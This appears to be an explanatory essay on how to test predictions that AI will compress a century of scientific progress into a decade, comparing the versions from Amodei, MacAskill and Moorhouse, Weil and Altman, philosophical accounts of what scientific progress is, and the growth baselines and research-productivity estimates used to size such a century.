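# How to measure "a century of scientific progress"

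## What the claim says and what it leaves open

Since 2024, several leaders of AI companies and some outside researchers have predicted that advanced AI will bring decades of scientific progress within a few years. The best-known figure is a hundred years of progress in ten. Such a prediction is a compression claim, meaning that it says AI will bring a given number of years of progress in a much shorter time. Companies present these claims to investors, and philosophers use them to reason about what governments should prepare for.

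Testing a claim about "a century of scientific progress" requires defining a year of progress, and science has no agreed unit. There are records of papers, patents, economic productivity and cancer survival, but they measure different things and need not move together. The claim could therefore be true of the same ten years by one measure and false by another. The people who make the claim do not all have the same measure in mind.

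### The main versions

The most often repeated version of the claim comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei predicted that five to ten years with AI would bring as much progress in biology and medicine as human biologists would otherwise make in the next 50 to 100. He extends the prediction to neuroscience, but not to physics, engineering or science as a whole.

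Amodei estimates that biology gets about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene editor CRISPR, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. Amodei thinks powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, because they depend on talent more than on money or laboratory time. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly. Some came years late. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. Many began as scrappy projects or afterthoughts. Since most don't depend on one another, AI could pursue many at once.

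Amodei admits that all this is a guess. Its weakest step is the last one, from discoveries to progress. Suppose major discoveries drive half of progress and AI multiplies them by ten. If the other half kept its old pace, total progress would be 5.5 times as fast. To reach ten times, everything else in biology would have to speed up as much as the discoveries, which Amodei asserts but does not show. Amodei is also "very skeptical" that a hundred years of progress could happen in one year, because experiments take time and build on earlier experiments, but is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years.

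Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, make a much wider claim. They ask the reader to imagine every scientific, intellectual and technological development the world would see by 2125 if progress kept roughly the pace of the last century, and then to imagine all of it arriving in ten years. Their list for the past century runs from quantum theory and penicillin to second-wave feminism and existentialism. Their calculations, however, use total factor productivity (TFP), which is economic output per unit of labour and capital combined. Economists use this narrower measure as a proxy for technology, and it does not cover developments such as existentialism.

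The two versions also differ on medicine. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect uneven progress, fastest where researchers can advance by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, and slower in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Their claim, unlike Amodei's, could come true even if medicine lagged well behind the average.

In February 2026, Kevin Weil, who leads OpenAI's work on AI for science, offered a smaller number. He spoke of doing "the next 25 years of science in the next five" and so having the science and technology of 2050 in 2030 (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5*). He framed this as an "if" and did not say what unit of progress he meant. The supporting evidence was a set of Erdős problems, open questions in mathematics left by Paul Erdős, that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had helped to solve. The mathematician Terence Tao, who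 verified the solutions, called these problems the "lowest hanging fruit". The solutions show AI contributing to mathematics, but Weil did not give the rule needed to convert a handful of solved problems into years of progress.

### Flows, stocks and years

Any such rule relies on a few ideas from economics and statistics. A flow is what a field produces in a year, and a stock is what it has accumulated so far. If a field's flow is one major discovery a year, it adds a hundred discoveries to its stock over a century. If the flow is constant, multiplying it by ten compresses that century of discoveries into ten years.

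Growth can greatly increase the speedup that a compression claim requires. A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises each year, and the quantity's doubling time is the number of years it takes to double. Productivity that grows by 1.25% a year, the rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, doubles in about 56 years; at ten times that rate, it would double in about six. If a field's yearly output grows by 4% a year, the field will produce over 1,200 times this year's output in the next hundred years. To fit that into a decade, its yearly output would have to average about 120 times its present level, rather than ten times.

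The baseline rate is the pace used to measure the speed-up. The counterfactual is what would have happened over the same years without the AI, which nobody can observe. If Google DeepMind had never built AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, laboratories would have kept finding those shapes by experiment, at a pace researchers can only estimate.

Such an estimate yields a year-equivalent, the number of years the baseline would have needed to reach the same level of the chosen quantity. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have taken 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one. That is 80 year-equivalents of protein structures, but not 80 years of biology, or even of protein science. They note that experiments reveal properties essential to how drugs work that AlphaFold's predictions leave out.

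### The blanks

Every version of the claim has to specify the quantity, the baseline, the fields, the start time, the end time, and the judge. The first five are described below.

| Version | Quantity | Baseline | Fields | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Major discoveries in the argument, "progress" in the prediction | What human biologists would achieve unaided | Biology, medicine, neuroscience | When "powerful AI" exists | 5 to 10 years later |
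| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | Technologies, discoveries and ideas in the definition, TFP in the model | Average pace of the last century | All | When AI research effort matches human effort | 10 years later or sooner |
| Weil, 2026, in Buntz | None named | None named | "Science" and "technology" | February 2026 | 2030 |

Amodei's prediction specifies both periods, but its ranges allow anything from a fivefold speed-up (fifty years of progress in ten) to a twentyfold one (a hundred years in five). The essay also restates the prediction as all the progress that biology and medicine would have made "in the whole 21st century", which is a different amount. About 76 years of the century remained in 2024, and that number shrinks each year that powerful AI fails to arrive, whereas "the next 50-100 years" is the same length whenever one starts counting.

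Amodei's baseline is also hard to estimate because it is what humans could do without AI. He suggests several methods: look at what the 20th century achieved, extrapolate from the first two decades of the 21st, or ask what "10 CRISPRs and 50 CAR-Ts" would bring (CAR-T is a therapy that reprograms a patient's immune cells). These methods may give different answers. Unaided science is also becoming hard to find. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists and found that nearly half use some form of AI every day. A baseline drawn from the 2020s will therefore already include some of the AI effect it is meant to help isolate.

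Whether present evidence bears on the claim depends on when the period of faster progress starts. Amodei's version starts with "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks, direct laboratory equipment, and run as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse start the decade at parity, the point at which AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. Neither version covers the pace of science before its starting conditions are met.

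So a slow 2026 would not refute them. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, scientists said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. In a forty-hour week, that leaves time for about a fifth more work, far short of ten times as much, and the time saved may or may not lead to more knowledge. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Such figures are relevant to Weil's version, because its five years have already started, but not to the other two.

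This protection also means that the claim can never fail if the system never arrives. In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, in which case the claim would be judged between 2031 and 2036. Amodei later wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it could be one to two years away or considerably further out. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity likely within two decades, so their ten years might end as late as 2055, although the acceleration might begin before 2030, according to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a short summary of their paper. It makes sense to split each claim into two predictions, one about when the system arrives and one about what follows, and to score them separately.

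That in turn requires someone to declare that the clock has started, and none of the three versions names a person or body to do so. This omission matters as much at the start as at the finish. AI models have already proved theorems that were previously unproven, one of Amodei's own examples of what powerful AI would do. But the definition has many conditions, and no one can test whether a model is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner". A defender of the claim could say for years that the clock has not started, while a critic could insist that it already has.

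### Restatements in late 2026

Amodei returned to the prediction several times in the second half of 2026, but changed what it counted. In August, he wrote that AI could help cure most human diseases within five to ten years, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026). Mion (2026) reported the same forecast in September in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. The forecast now counts cured diseases and no longer refers to a hundred years of progress. Mion also reports that Anthropic's model Claude had found a molecular machine that may be a new way of editing genes. If it is, it would count as one major discovery under the 2024 argument, but would not add to a count of cured diseases until it cured one.

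In November Amodei repeated the forecast in a video for investors ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing, this time for cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness, in under ten years. Reporters differed on how strong the promise was. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) uses "eliminate" in its headline. The Chinese-language *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), from 凤凰网, describes the diseases becoming a thing of the past. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) describes them no longer being major unsolved challenges for medicine. A disease could meet that last description and still kill many people. EconoTimes also notes that the timetable in the 2024 essay depended on the arrival of powerful AI. Without that condition the forecast is easier to test, because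 its deadline is late 2036 however AI develops.

The older wording is still used alongside the new one. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* (2026) keeps the figure of a century, but uses the upper end of both of Amodei's ranges and narrows biology and medicine to medicine.

The largest number came in December from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. In EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* (2026), Altman says that one year of AI-assisted work could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, given enough computing power. Amodei had found the bottom of that range very hard to believe. Part of the gap comes from what each of them counts. Altman added that a drug candidate found within weeks would still have to go through trials, manufacturing and approval, so his estimate covers only discovery, while the investor video also includes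 getting treatments to patients. Altman sounds less certain in a translated transcript of a podcast conversation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜，下一代AI将发明过去无法发明的东西* (2026). The host brings up a thousand years of invention in one year. Altman replies that people find it hard to form an intuition about the scale, whether it is a thousand years, a hundred or something else, and has no strong view of how much the need for physical data will slow biology and medicine.

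Governments have set smaller targets. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Science*, a news digest, one aim of the US Department of Energy's AI research programme, the Genesis Mission, is to double the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade. This target is more specific than Weil's or Altman's claims, since it includes a country, a factor, a deadline and a partly defined quantity. Research productivity is the rate of progress divided by the research effort behind it. If it rose steadily to twice its present level over ten years, and effort stayed the same, the decade would produce about as much progress as fifteen years at the old rate. "Impact" is less clear, because it could mean influence on other scientists, on the economy or on people's health.

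## Deciding what kind of thing scientific progress is

Measuring a century of scientific progress requires deciding what makes a later state of science better than an earlier one. Philosophers have four main answers: it is closer to the truth, contains more knowledge, solves more problems, or provides more understanding. The choice makes little difference when judging the great discoveries of the past, but it matters for some of what AI now produces, such as accurate predictions without explanations.

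All four accounts concern cognitive progress, which means improvement in theories, findings and other representations of the world. Bigger budgets and better-trained scientists may help bring it about, but are not examples of it. The accounts also apply to one topic at a time. In *The Noetic Approach*, Finnur Dellsén doubts that there is a universally correct way to weigh progress on one topic, such as COVID-19, against progress on another. If he is right, even a perfect account would not give a total for science as a whole.

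### Getting closer to the truth

From the early 19th century to 1926, physicists and chemists went through five models of the atom. Dalton's atom was indivisible, Thomson's contained electrons, Rutherford's had a nucleus, Bohr's had fixed orbits, and Schrödinger's was fully quantum-mechanical. At least the first four models are false, but each new model improved on the one before. Dellsén's survey *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts* (2018) uses this sequence to motivate the truthlikeness account, on which science progresses when a new theory is closer to the truth than the one it replaces.

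Karl Popper, who proposed the idea, called a theory closer to the truth if it had more true consequences and fewer false ones. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed that this definition cannot rank two false theories, which is exactly what the atom example needs. Ilkka Niiniluoto later built a measure that can, and explains it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002). One lists every complete answer to a question, only one of which is true, and assigns a distance between 0 and 1 to each pair of answers. A theory *g* may allow several answers. Its truthlikeness is

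Tr(*g*) = 1 − (*a* × D_min + *b* × D_sum)

Here D_min is the distance from the truth to the nearest answer that the theory allows. D_sum is the sum of the distances from the truth to all the answers the theory allows, divided by the same sum for all possible answers. The weight *a* reflects how much one cares about coming close to the truth, and *b* reflects how much one cares about ruling out answers far from it.

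Suppose a star has eight planets, and astronomers consider only the numbers from six to ten. The distance between two numbers is their difference divided by four. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.25, the theory "ten planets" scores 0.67, while "somewhere from six to ten", which is the same as admitting ignorance, scores 0.75. If the weights are swapped, "ten" scores 0.71 and ignorance scores 0.50. So whether moving from ignorance to "ten" is progress depends on how someone chooses the weights. Niiniluoto judges that setting *a* to twice *b* often gives reasonable results.

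Miller's main objection is that the scores also depend on the language in which the theories are stated. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the forecast "cold, rainy, windy" makes one mistake and "cold, dry, still" makes three. But someone could instead describe the weather by whether it is hot, whether heat and rain go together (both present or both absent), and whether heat and wind do. In those terms, the first forecast makes three mistakes and the second only one, although neither forecast has changed.

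Niiniluoto replies that a comparison makes sense only between rival answers to the same question, after translation into a common language. Newton's theory can be compared with Einstein's, but not with Darwin's. This allows theories to be ranked within a question, but it doesn't provide a single scale for measuring all of science. Since nobody knows the true answer in advance, scientists can only estimate a theory's truthlikeness, by averaging its closeness to each possible answer, weighted by how probable that answer is on the evidence. Later evidence can change the estimate. Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift would have scored low when he proposed it and much higher after geologists found support for it. The account is easiest to apply to questions with numerical answers, where a measurer can check how far the errors of successive theories have shrunk.

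### Accumulating knowledge

Alexander Bird argues in *What is Scientific Progress?* (2007) that progress is precisely the accumulation of scientific knowledge. To know something, a person must believe it, have good grounds for it, and be right. On this view, someone measuring progress would count well-established findings.

The argument for requiring good grounds is that a lucky guess is not progress. The French physicist René Blondlot believed in "N-rays" because of unreliable observations. N-rays do not exist, but Bird asks us to imagine that they do. Blondlot's belief would then be true, but Bird thinks it would not be scientific progress. Darrell Rowbottom's *What scientific progress is not* (2010) argues that a change in belief can be progressive without being justified. Rowbottom and others treat evidence as a means of reaching the truth, not as part of what progress is. The dispute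 matters less to someone measuring progress than to a philosopher, because nobody can count a true guess as progress until there is evidence for it.

False theories are a harder problem for Bird. Nobody can know something false, so the first four models of the atom would seem to add no knowledge. Bird answers that a false theory can entail a weaker claim that is true, such as the claim that the theory is approximately right, and that scientists accumulate knowledge of these weaker claims. Niiniluoto objects that this does not fit every case, since astronomers rejected Ptolemy's Earth-centred system outright and did not keep it as an approximation.

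Pieces of knowledge also differ in how much they are worth. Bird imagines researchers who measure and classify the billions of grains of sand on a beach, and concedes that the many facts they gained would add little to progress. Dellsén's *Scientific Progress: Knowledge versus Understanding* (2016) reports Bird's answer that the account "says nothing about the rate of progress". A compression claim is solely about that rate, so anyone using Bird's account to test one would have to add a scale of importance that Bird does not provide.

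### Solving problems

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, and the philosopher Larry Laudan defined scientific progress as getting better at solving problems, without reference to truth. In 1977 Laudan offered something close to a formula, which starts with the number and importance of the empirical problems a theory solves and subtracts the number and importance of the anomalies and conceptual problems it generates. An anomaly is a problem that a rival theory solves and this one does not, and a conceptual problem is a fault in the theory itself, such as a contradiction.

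This account is attractive because scientists can tell whether they are making this kind of progress, whereas they cannot inspect the truth directly. Weil's solved Erdős problems also look most like evidence of progress under this account.

Its critics object that it counts solutions to problems that never existed. The 14th-century scholar Nicole d'Oresme believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. It can't, but a theory explaining why it did would have solved a problem by the standards of the time. Laudan accepts this consequence. He thinks so many past theories have turned out false that nobody could apply a test of progress that relied on truth. His position is consistent, but it means that medieval explanations of how bloodletting cured disease were progress when doctors accepted them. Few people who hope for a century of medical progress in a decade would accept a measure that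 counted those explanations.

Even genuine problems are hard to count. Working out the orbit of Mars is one problem, or infinitely many if predicting the planet's position at each moment counts as a separate problem. Yafeng Shan, in *A New Functional Approach to Scientific Progress*, adds that problems differ in importance, that nobody knows how to quantify those differences, and that anomalies and conceptual problems have no obvious common scale.

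A further difficulty, which Kuhn noticed, is that a new theory usually keeps much, but not all, of the old theory's ability to solve problems. Philosophers call the part that disappears a Kuhn loss. One of Kuhn's examples is phlogiston, a substance that 18th-century chemists thought metals contained. It explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, and the oxygen theory that replaced it didn't explain this.

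Suppose an old theory solves 100 problems, and its successor solves 80 of them and 40 new ones. Someone who adds up solutions as journals publish them records a gain of 40, but the stock of problems the field can solve has grown by only 20, because 20 old solutions were lost. It is debatable whether to subtract those losses, because the new theory may imply that some of the old questions made no sense, and Laudan counts dismissing a bad question as progress. A new theory, even a true one, may also start out with fewer solutions than the mature theory it replaces, so a ten-year test that ended just after the change would show science going backwards.

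Shan proposes that science progresses when researchers come up with more useful problems together with their solutions. "Useful" means that others can repeat the approach, rely on it to tackle unsolved problems, and use it to generate testable problems in more areas. Gregor Mendel's work on peas fits this account well because it gave later biologists a method as well as a result. Biologists neglected it from 1865 until 1900, which Shan takes as evidence against Kuhn and Laudan's belief that a scientific community can recognise its own progress. Dellsén objects that the account is too strict, because physicists made progress each time they applied Newton's mechanics to another phenomenon, even though they proposed no new approach. In *The Functional Approach* (2022), Shan keeps the general idea that science progresses when it fulfils its key functions better, but neither version provides a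 way to calculate progress.

### Growing understanding

In a 2016 article, Dellsén proposes that science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world. Two examples show how this differs from Bird's view. In 1905 Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, as the effect of moving molecules. The theory he used was still disputed, and he was not sure that the movements he predicted were the ones observers had seen. Einstein therefore arguably had knowledge of neither the theory nor the phenomenon, yet few physicists would deny that his explanation was progress. The second example is a satirical article reporting that births outside Berlin's hospitals rose along with the number of storks nearby. This correlation is knowledge, but it doesn't help anyone explain or predict anything.

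The usual objection is that science also advances by collecting facts, for example by cataloguing stars. Dellsén replies that raw data promote progress but are not progress themselves, just as setting an alarm helps a person get up early but is not itself getting up. Dellsén would not much mind a looser definition that also counted what promotes progress.

In *The Noetic Approach*, Dellsén revises the account. He defines understanding as having an accurate and comprehensive model of what a phenomenon depends on. Science progresses when it makes public the information that lets people improve such models, so a discovery that a company keeps secret does not count as progress. In principle, one could test whether scientists can explain and predict more than they could ten years ago, but Dellsén admits that it is hard to see how to measure increases in understanding or knowledge.

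### Four cases

The accounts disagree about cases that are now real or nearly real. AlphaFold's predicted protein structures resemble the database in the table below, and the theorems that AI proved in 2026 bring the unexplained proof closer to reality. Defenders of an account might dispute some of the table's verdicts, which come from applying the definitions above.

| Case | Closer to the truth | More knowledge | More problems solved | More understanding |
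|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine-checked proof that nobody understands | Yes, if the theorem settles a separate question | Yes, if mathematicians have good reason to trust the checker | Yes, if mathematicians accept it as a solution | Little or none until someone grasps why the theorem holds |
| A large database of accurate predictions without an explanation | Yes | Yes, if the method's record justifies belief | Yes for prediction, no for explanation | Partial |
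| A well-supported theory later found false | Yes, if it was closer than its predecessor | Only the true claims it contained | Yes, for the problems it solved by the standards of its time | Yes, if it identified the factors that matter |
| A vaccine that works for reasons not yet known | Yes, but only the finding that it works | Yes, the knowledge that it works | The practical problem is solved; why it works is a new one | Partial: what prevents the disease, but not how |

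The proof is awkward for the truthlikeness account because the theorem already follows from the axioms, so strictly it adds no content to what mathematicians accept. Dellsén raises the same objection with Newton's explanation of Kepler's laws. Niiniluoto replies that scientists do not know everything their theories imply, so working out a consequence can solve a new problem. Rowbottom argues in *Scientific Progress Without Increasing Verisimilitude* that science can progress without its theories getting closer to the truth. The proof is easier to count as progress on the understanding account. Dellsén compares scientific understanding to understanding a proof, which takes more than knowing that the premises and the conclusion are true.

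On Dellsén's account, the database counts as partial progress because reliable prediction is part of understanding. Someone who can forecast storms from a barometer understands the weather a little, even without knowing why the barometer works. Kabir Bakshi, in a 2025 draft called *On Scientific Progress*, argues that machine learning is a counterexample to this account. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider rely on it to pick out important particle collisions, and it has plainly advanced their field, though the workings of the networks remain opaque. Dellsén asks for understanding of the particles, not of the software, which weakens the objection. But Dellsén also requires an ability to anticipate what would happen if circumstances were different, and a fixed list of predictions offers little of that, though a model that researchers can query about new cases offers more.

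Someone using Bird's account to measure progress might have to remove findings from the total years after counting them, if those findings turn out to be false. Their verdict on a decade of research would therefore still be provisional when the decade ended.

### Progress in science and progress from science

The vaccine would save lives even if nobody ever learned how it worked. On all four accounts, the lives saved are a result of scientific progress, not part of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates cognitive progress from the technological and social progress that may follow from it, such as better tools, prosperity and quality of life.

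Of the compression claims, Amodei's 2024 argument and Altman's estimate are about discoveries, while Amodei's 2026 forecast is about cures. Biologists could learn a century's worth about cancer while death rates hardly moved, or they could find a drug by luck that cut deaths and learn little from it.

Some philosophers would not separate scientific progress from technological progress. Heather Douglas defines scientific progress as a growing capacity to predict, control, manipulate and intervene, so a vaccine that works is progress whether or not anyone can explain it. Niiniluoto objects that such definitions reduce scientific progress to technological progress. Separating the two is more useful for testing a claim about compressing a century of progress into less time, because a single combined total could hide a standstill in knowledge behind a surge in treatments, or the reverse.

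Research tools are a hard case because it is unclear whether they are part of scientific progress or only promote it. Bakshi notes that roughly eighty of the hundred most-cited scientific papers are about methods or techniques, and the most cited of all describes a 1951 test for the amount of protein in a solution. Defenders of the truth, knowledge and understanding accounts usually say that tools promote progress without constituting it. Bakshi replies that almost anything can promote progress, including a peace treaty that frees money for research. Bird tries to exclude the treaty by crediting only what is "directly connected" to the cognitive goal of science, but Bakshi objects, with some justification, that nobody has said what "directly" means. Anyone measuring progress can avoid this problem by listing in advance which kinds of tool count. The list would matter a great deal for Amodei's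 argument, in which the major discoveries are usually tools such as CRISPR. Ten times as many tools would already be a large part of the predicted speed-up if tools count in their own right, but otherwise they would count only once biologists had used them to learn something.

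## Setting the baseline: how much is a hundred years of progress?

People who agree on what counts as scientific progress can still disagree about how much of it makes up a century's worth. Most possible measures of scientific progress have been growing for a long time, so the amount differs greatly depending on whether "a century" means the last hundred years, a hundred years at today's pace, or the next hundred years.

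### Three sizes of a century

Suppose a field's yearly output grows by 4.1% a year, about as fast as the number of scientific publications has grown. Let *g* be this growth rate, 0.041, and let the unit be a year of present output. The formulas below treat growth as continuous, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Meaning of "a century" | Formula | Years of present output | Average pace for a ten-year version | Time on the existing trend |
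|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last hundred years' output | (1 − (1 + *g*)⁻¹⁰⁰) / ln(1 + *g*) | 24 | 2.4 times the present rate | 17 years |
| A hundred years at today's rate | 100 | 100 | 10 times | 40 years |
| The next hundred years on trend | ((1 + *g*)¹⁰⁰ − 1) / ln(1 + *g*) | 1,360 | 136 times | 100 years |

The last century's total is small because the field produced little in its early years. Its annual output a hundred years ago was one fifty-sixth of today's, and if the same trend continues, the next century's total will be 56 times the last century's. On that trend, the field will match the output of the past hundred years within another 17, without any help from AI. It will produce about 12 years' worth of output at today's rate in the coming decade. Producing the last century's output in that decade would therefore require only twice the output already expected, while producing the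 next century's would require 110 times the expected output.

The gap is narrower in a field that grows slowly. If output grows 1% a year, the last century produced as much as 63 years at today's rate, and the next century would produce as much as 171 years at that rate.

Amodei's prediction and MacAskill and Moorhouse's are both about the future, so "a century of progress" most naturally means what the next hundred years would produce if progress stayed on trend. Using the 20th century's achievements as the baseline, as Amodei suggests, would set it far too low if biology's output grows at anything close to 4% a year.

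### Growth that compounds and growth that adds

Total factor productivity is a level rather than a yearly output, so the calculation is different. If it grows 1.25% a year, it rises by a factor of 1.0125¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.46 in a century. To rise as much in ten years, it would have to grow about 13% a year.

This assumes that productivity grows by a steady percentage, as most economic models do. Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that it rises by a steady amount instead. With US productivity set to 1 in 1947, Philippon finds that it has risen by roughly 0.025 to 0.028 a year since. Percentage growth has therefore slowed, from about 2.5% a year at first to half that once productivity had doubled.

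If the last century's 3.46-fold rise came in equal steps, the steps add up to 2.46 times the starting level, and another century of them would add 2.46/3.46, or 71%, to today's level. In Philippon's figures for American business, productivity stood at 3 in 2020 and rises by 0.027 a year, so a hundred years would add 2.7, or 90%. Fitting either amount into a decade takes growth of about 6% a year, half the rate needed to fit in a century of compounding growth. A decade that multiplied productivity by 3.46 would equal a hundred years of compounding growth, but between 270 and 350 years of additive growth.

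Philippon fitted a straight line and a compounding curve to US data for 1947–1983 and used each to forecast 1984–2019. The straight line came close, but the compounding curve ended up far too high. Across 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, ten-year forecasts that assumed compounding had errors 30% to 60% larger than those that assumed additive growth. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports a formal test that can start with odds heavily in favour of compounding and updates them as the data come in. The US data up to 1960 were inconclusive, but by 2022 nearly all the probability had moved to additive growth. The three economists do not think growth is exactly linear, and they accept that a curve gentler than compounding might also fit.

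The straight line also gets steeper partway along. With productivity set to 1 in 1890, Jones and colleagues estimate that it rose by about 0.02 a year until the 1930s and by about 0.07 a year by 1950, after American industry had adopted electricity on a large scale. An additive baseline describes the pace between such changes but does not predict the next one. Anyone who accepts this baseline and still expects a century of progress in a decade is predicting another change, one that multiplies yearly gains by ten, compared with about three and a half for the last one.

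The choice between compound and additive growth also affects judgements about the past. Philippon imagines the productivity boom of the 1930s arriving twenty years early. US productivity today would then be 58% higher if growth compounds, but only 10% higher if it is additive. The same choice will affect estimates of how far AI has put the world ahead of its no-AI path.

### Changing the scale and changing the quantity

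Some disputes about how to measure progress don't affect the year-equivalent, because it is the same on any scale that preserves the order of the levels. If *B*(*t*) is the baseline level in year *t*, and the world reaches level *x*, the year-equivalent is the *t* at which *B*(*t*) = *x*. Replacing every level with its logarithm, its square or its score on an order-preserving index doesn't change that year. For example, if productivity starts at 1 and grows 1.25% a year, it reaches 3.46 after a hundred years, and its logarithm reaches 1.24 in the same year.

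Speed-up factors lack this property. If productivity rises 3.46-fold in a decade at a steady percentage, its logarithm grows ten times as fast as on the baseline. Its level rises by an average of 0.246 a year, about 20 times the baseline's first yearly gain. "Ten times as fast" therefore needs a stated scale, while "a hundred years' worth" does not. (Additive and compounding growth are not two scales for the same thing. They are different forecasts of where the baseline is going.)

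The choice of quantity matters much more. Productivity takes a century to grow 3.46-fold, but the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years, grows that much in under four. Even within one field, yearly output and total output can give different answers. Suppose the field in the table produced ten times its present output every year for a decade. At the trend growth rate, its yearly output would take 57 years to reach that level, but the field would take only 40 years to produce the decade's total.

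### More researchers for the same growth

A steady baseline can depend on an input that is anything but steady. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average pay of college graduates, which is the number of skilled people the money could have hired. This measure gives less weight to less able researchers because they earn less.

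In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth has declined. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41. Most of this fall comes from the extra effort, since it would have been 23-fold even if growth had held steady. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that, at this pace, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

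Computer chips are the best-known case of falling research productivity. Doubling the density of transistors took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The figure ranges from 8 to 26 depending on which industry spending one counts, and for Intel alone it is 347. Research productivity also fell in crop seeds, by about 5% a year, and at a similar rate in medical research on cancer and heart disease. Among listed companies it fell by about 10% a year on average, and it declined at more than 85% of them.

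Research productivity has fallen within chips and within seeds, as well as in the national figures. The national figures alone could mislead, because an economy that keeps adding new products could employ ever more researchers while the number working on each product, and what each of them achieves, stays the same. Bloom and colleagues (2020) report finding the fall "everywhere we look".

Part of the result comes from how Bloom and colleagues define an idea, as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage. They say a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Philippon reports an objection by Guzey and colleagues that the conclusion about chips reverses if one counts transistors instead of percentages. At a doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher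 was adding some 160,000 times as many by the end. The objection is weaker for the economy as a whole. If productivity has risen in equal steps since about 1930 while research effort has grown 23-fold, the average researcher now contributes about a twenty-third as much, even when gains are measured in absolute terms.

A newer paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), challenges the use of growth to judge whether ideas are getting harder to find. It links patents to census records of all US firms with employees, and examines separately how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. It finds that patents per dollar of research have risen since 1977. A 10% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.6% more patents at the start of the period and 4.8% more by 2016. The link between a firm's patents and its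 growth in sales per worker did not weaken. The growth that patents do not account for declined, perhaps because of regulation, market structure or smaller benefits from other firms' ideas.

Patents cover only some ideas, and Fort and colleagues concede that unpatented ideas might matter more and be getting harder to find. Their estimates also do not prove causation. Still, they weaken the case that productivity growth has fallen because of a shortage of discoveries. If they are right, AI could multiply discoveries without raising productivity much, because something other than a shortage of discoveries is holding it back.

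### From research effort to years of progress

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the estimates by Bloom and colleagues to work out how much more research a century in a decade would take. Their equation is

growth rate of *A* = α × *S*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of technology (measured by productivity), *S* is research effort, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, set at 0.75, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so a hundred times the effort makes progress only about 32 times as fast. The exponent β, set at 2.4, accounts for easier ideas being found first, so each time technology doubles, the same effort produces growth about 5.3 times slower.

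Growth is steady when these effects balance, which happens when *A* grows at λ/β times the rate of *S*. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume research effort grows by 4% a year, roughly its average over the past century. The baseline rate of productivity growth is therefore 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

The same equation shows how much the baseline owes to those extra researchers. If *S* stopped growing today, technology after *t* years would be

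*A* = (1 + β × 0.0125 × *t*)^(1/β)

times its present level. After a century that is 4^(1/2.4), or 1.8, instead of 3.5, and growth would have slowed to 0.3% a year. If research effort grew by 1% a year, the century would bring a doubling. This matters because the supply of human researchers cannot outgrow the population indefinitely, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put population growth at about 1% and falling. They nevertheless define a century of progress as one in which the number of researchers keeps rising by 4% a year. That sets a demanding target, but it may not be what would happen without AI. Against a baseline with no growth in research effort, a compressed century would take productivity growth of about 6% a year rather than 13%.

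To reach the larger target, progress must first become ten times as fast. Because some effort is duplicated, this takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5, times the effort. To hold that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year, ten times the usual rate, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. Together, the two steps require roughly 620 times the effort. Since effort is unlikely to jump overnight, MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate the increase needed if it grows smoothly, which is about one doubling a year, or 1,000-fold in all. They appear to have calculated their figures in yearly steps. Solving the equation continuously raises the requirement for smooth growth to about 2,700-fold.

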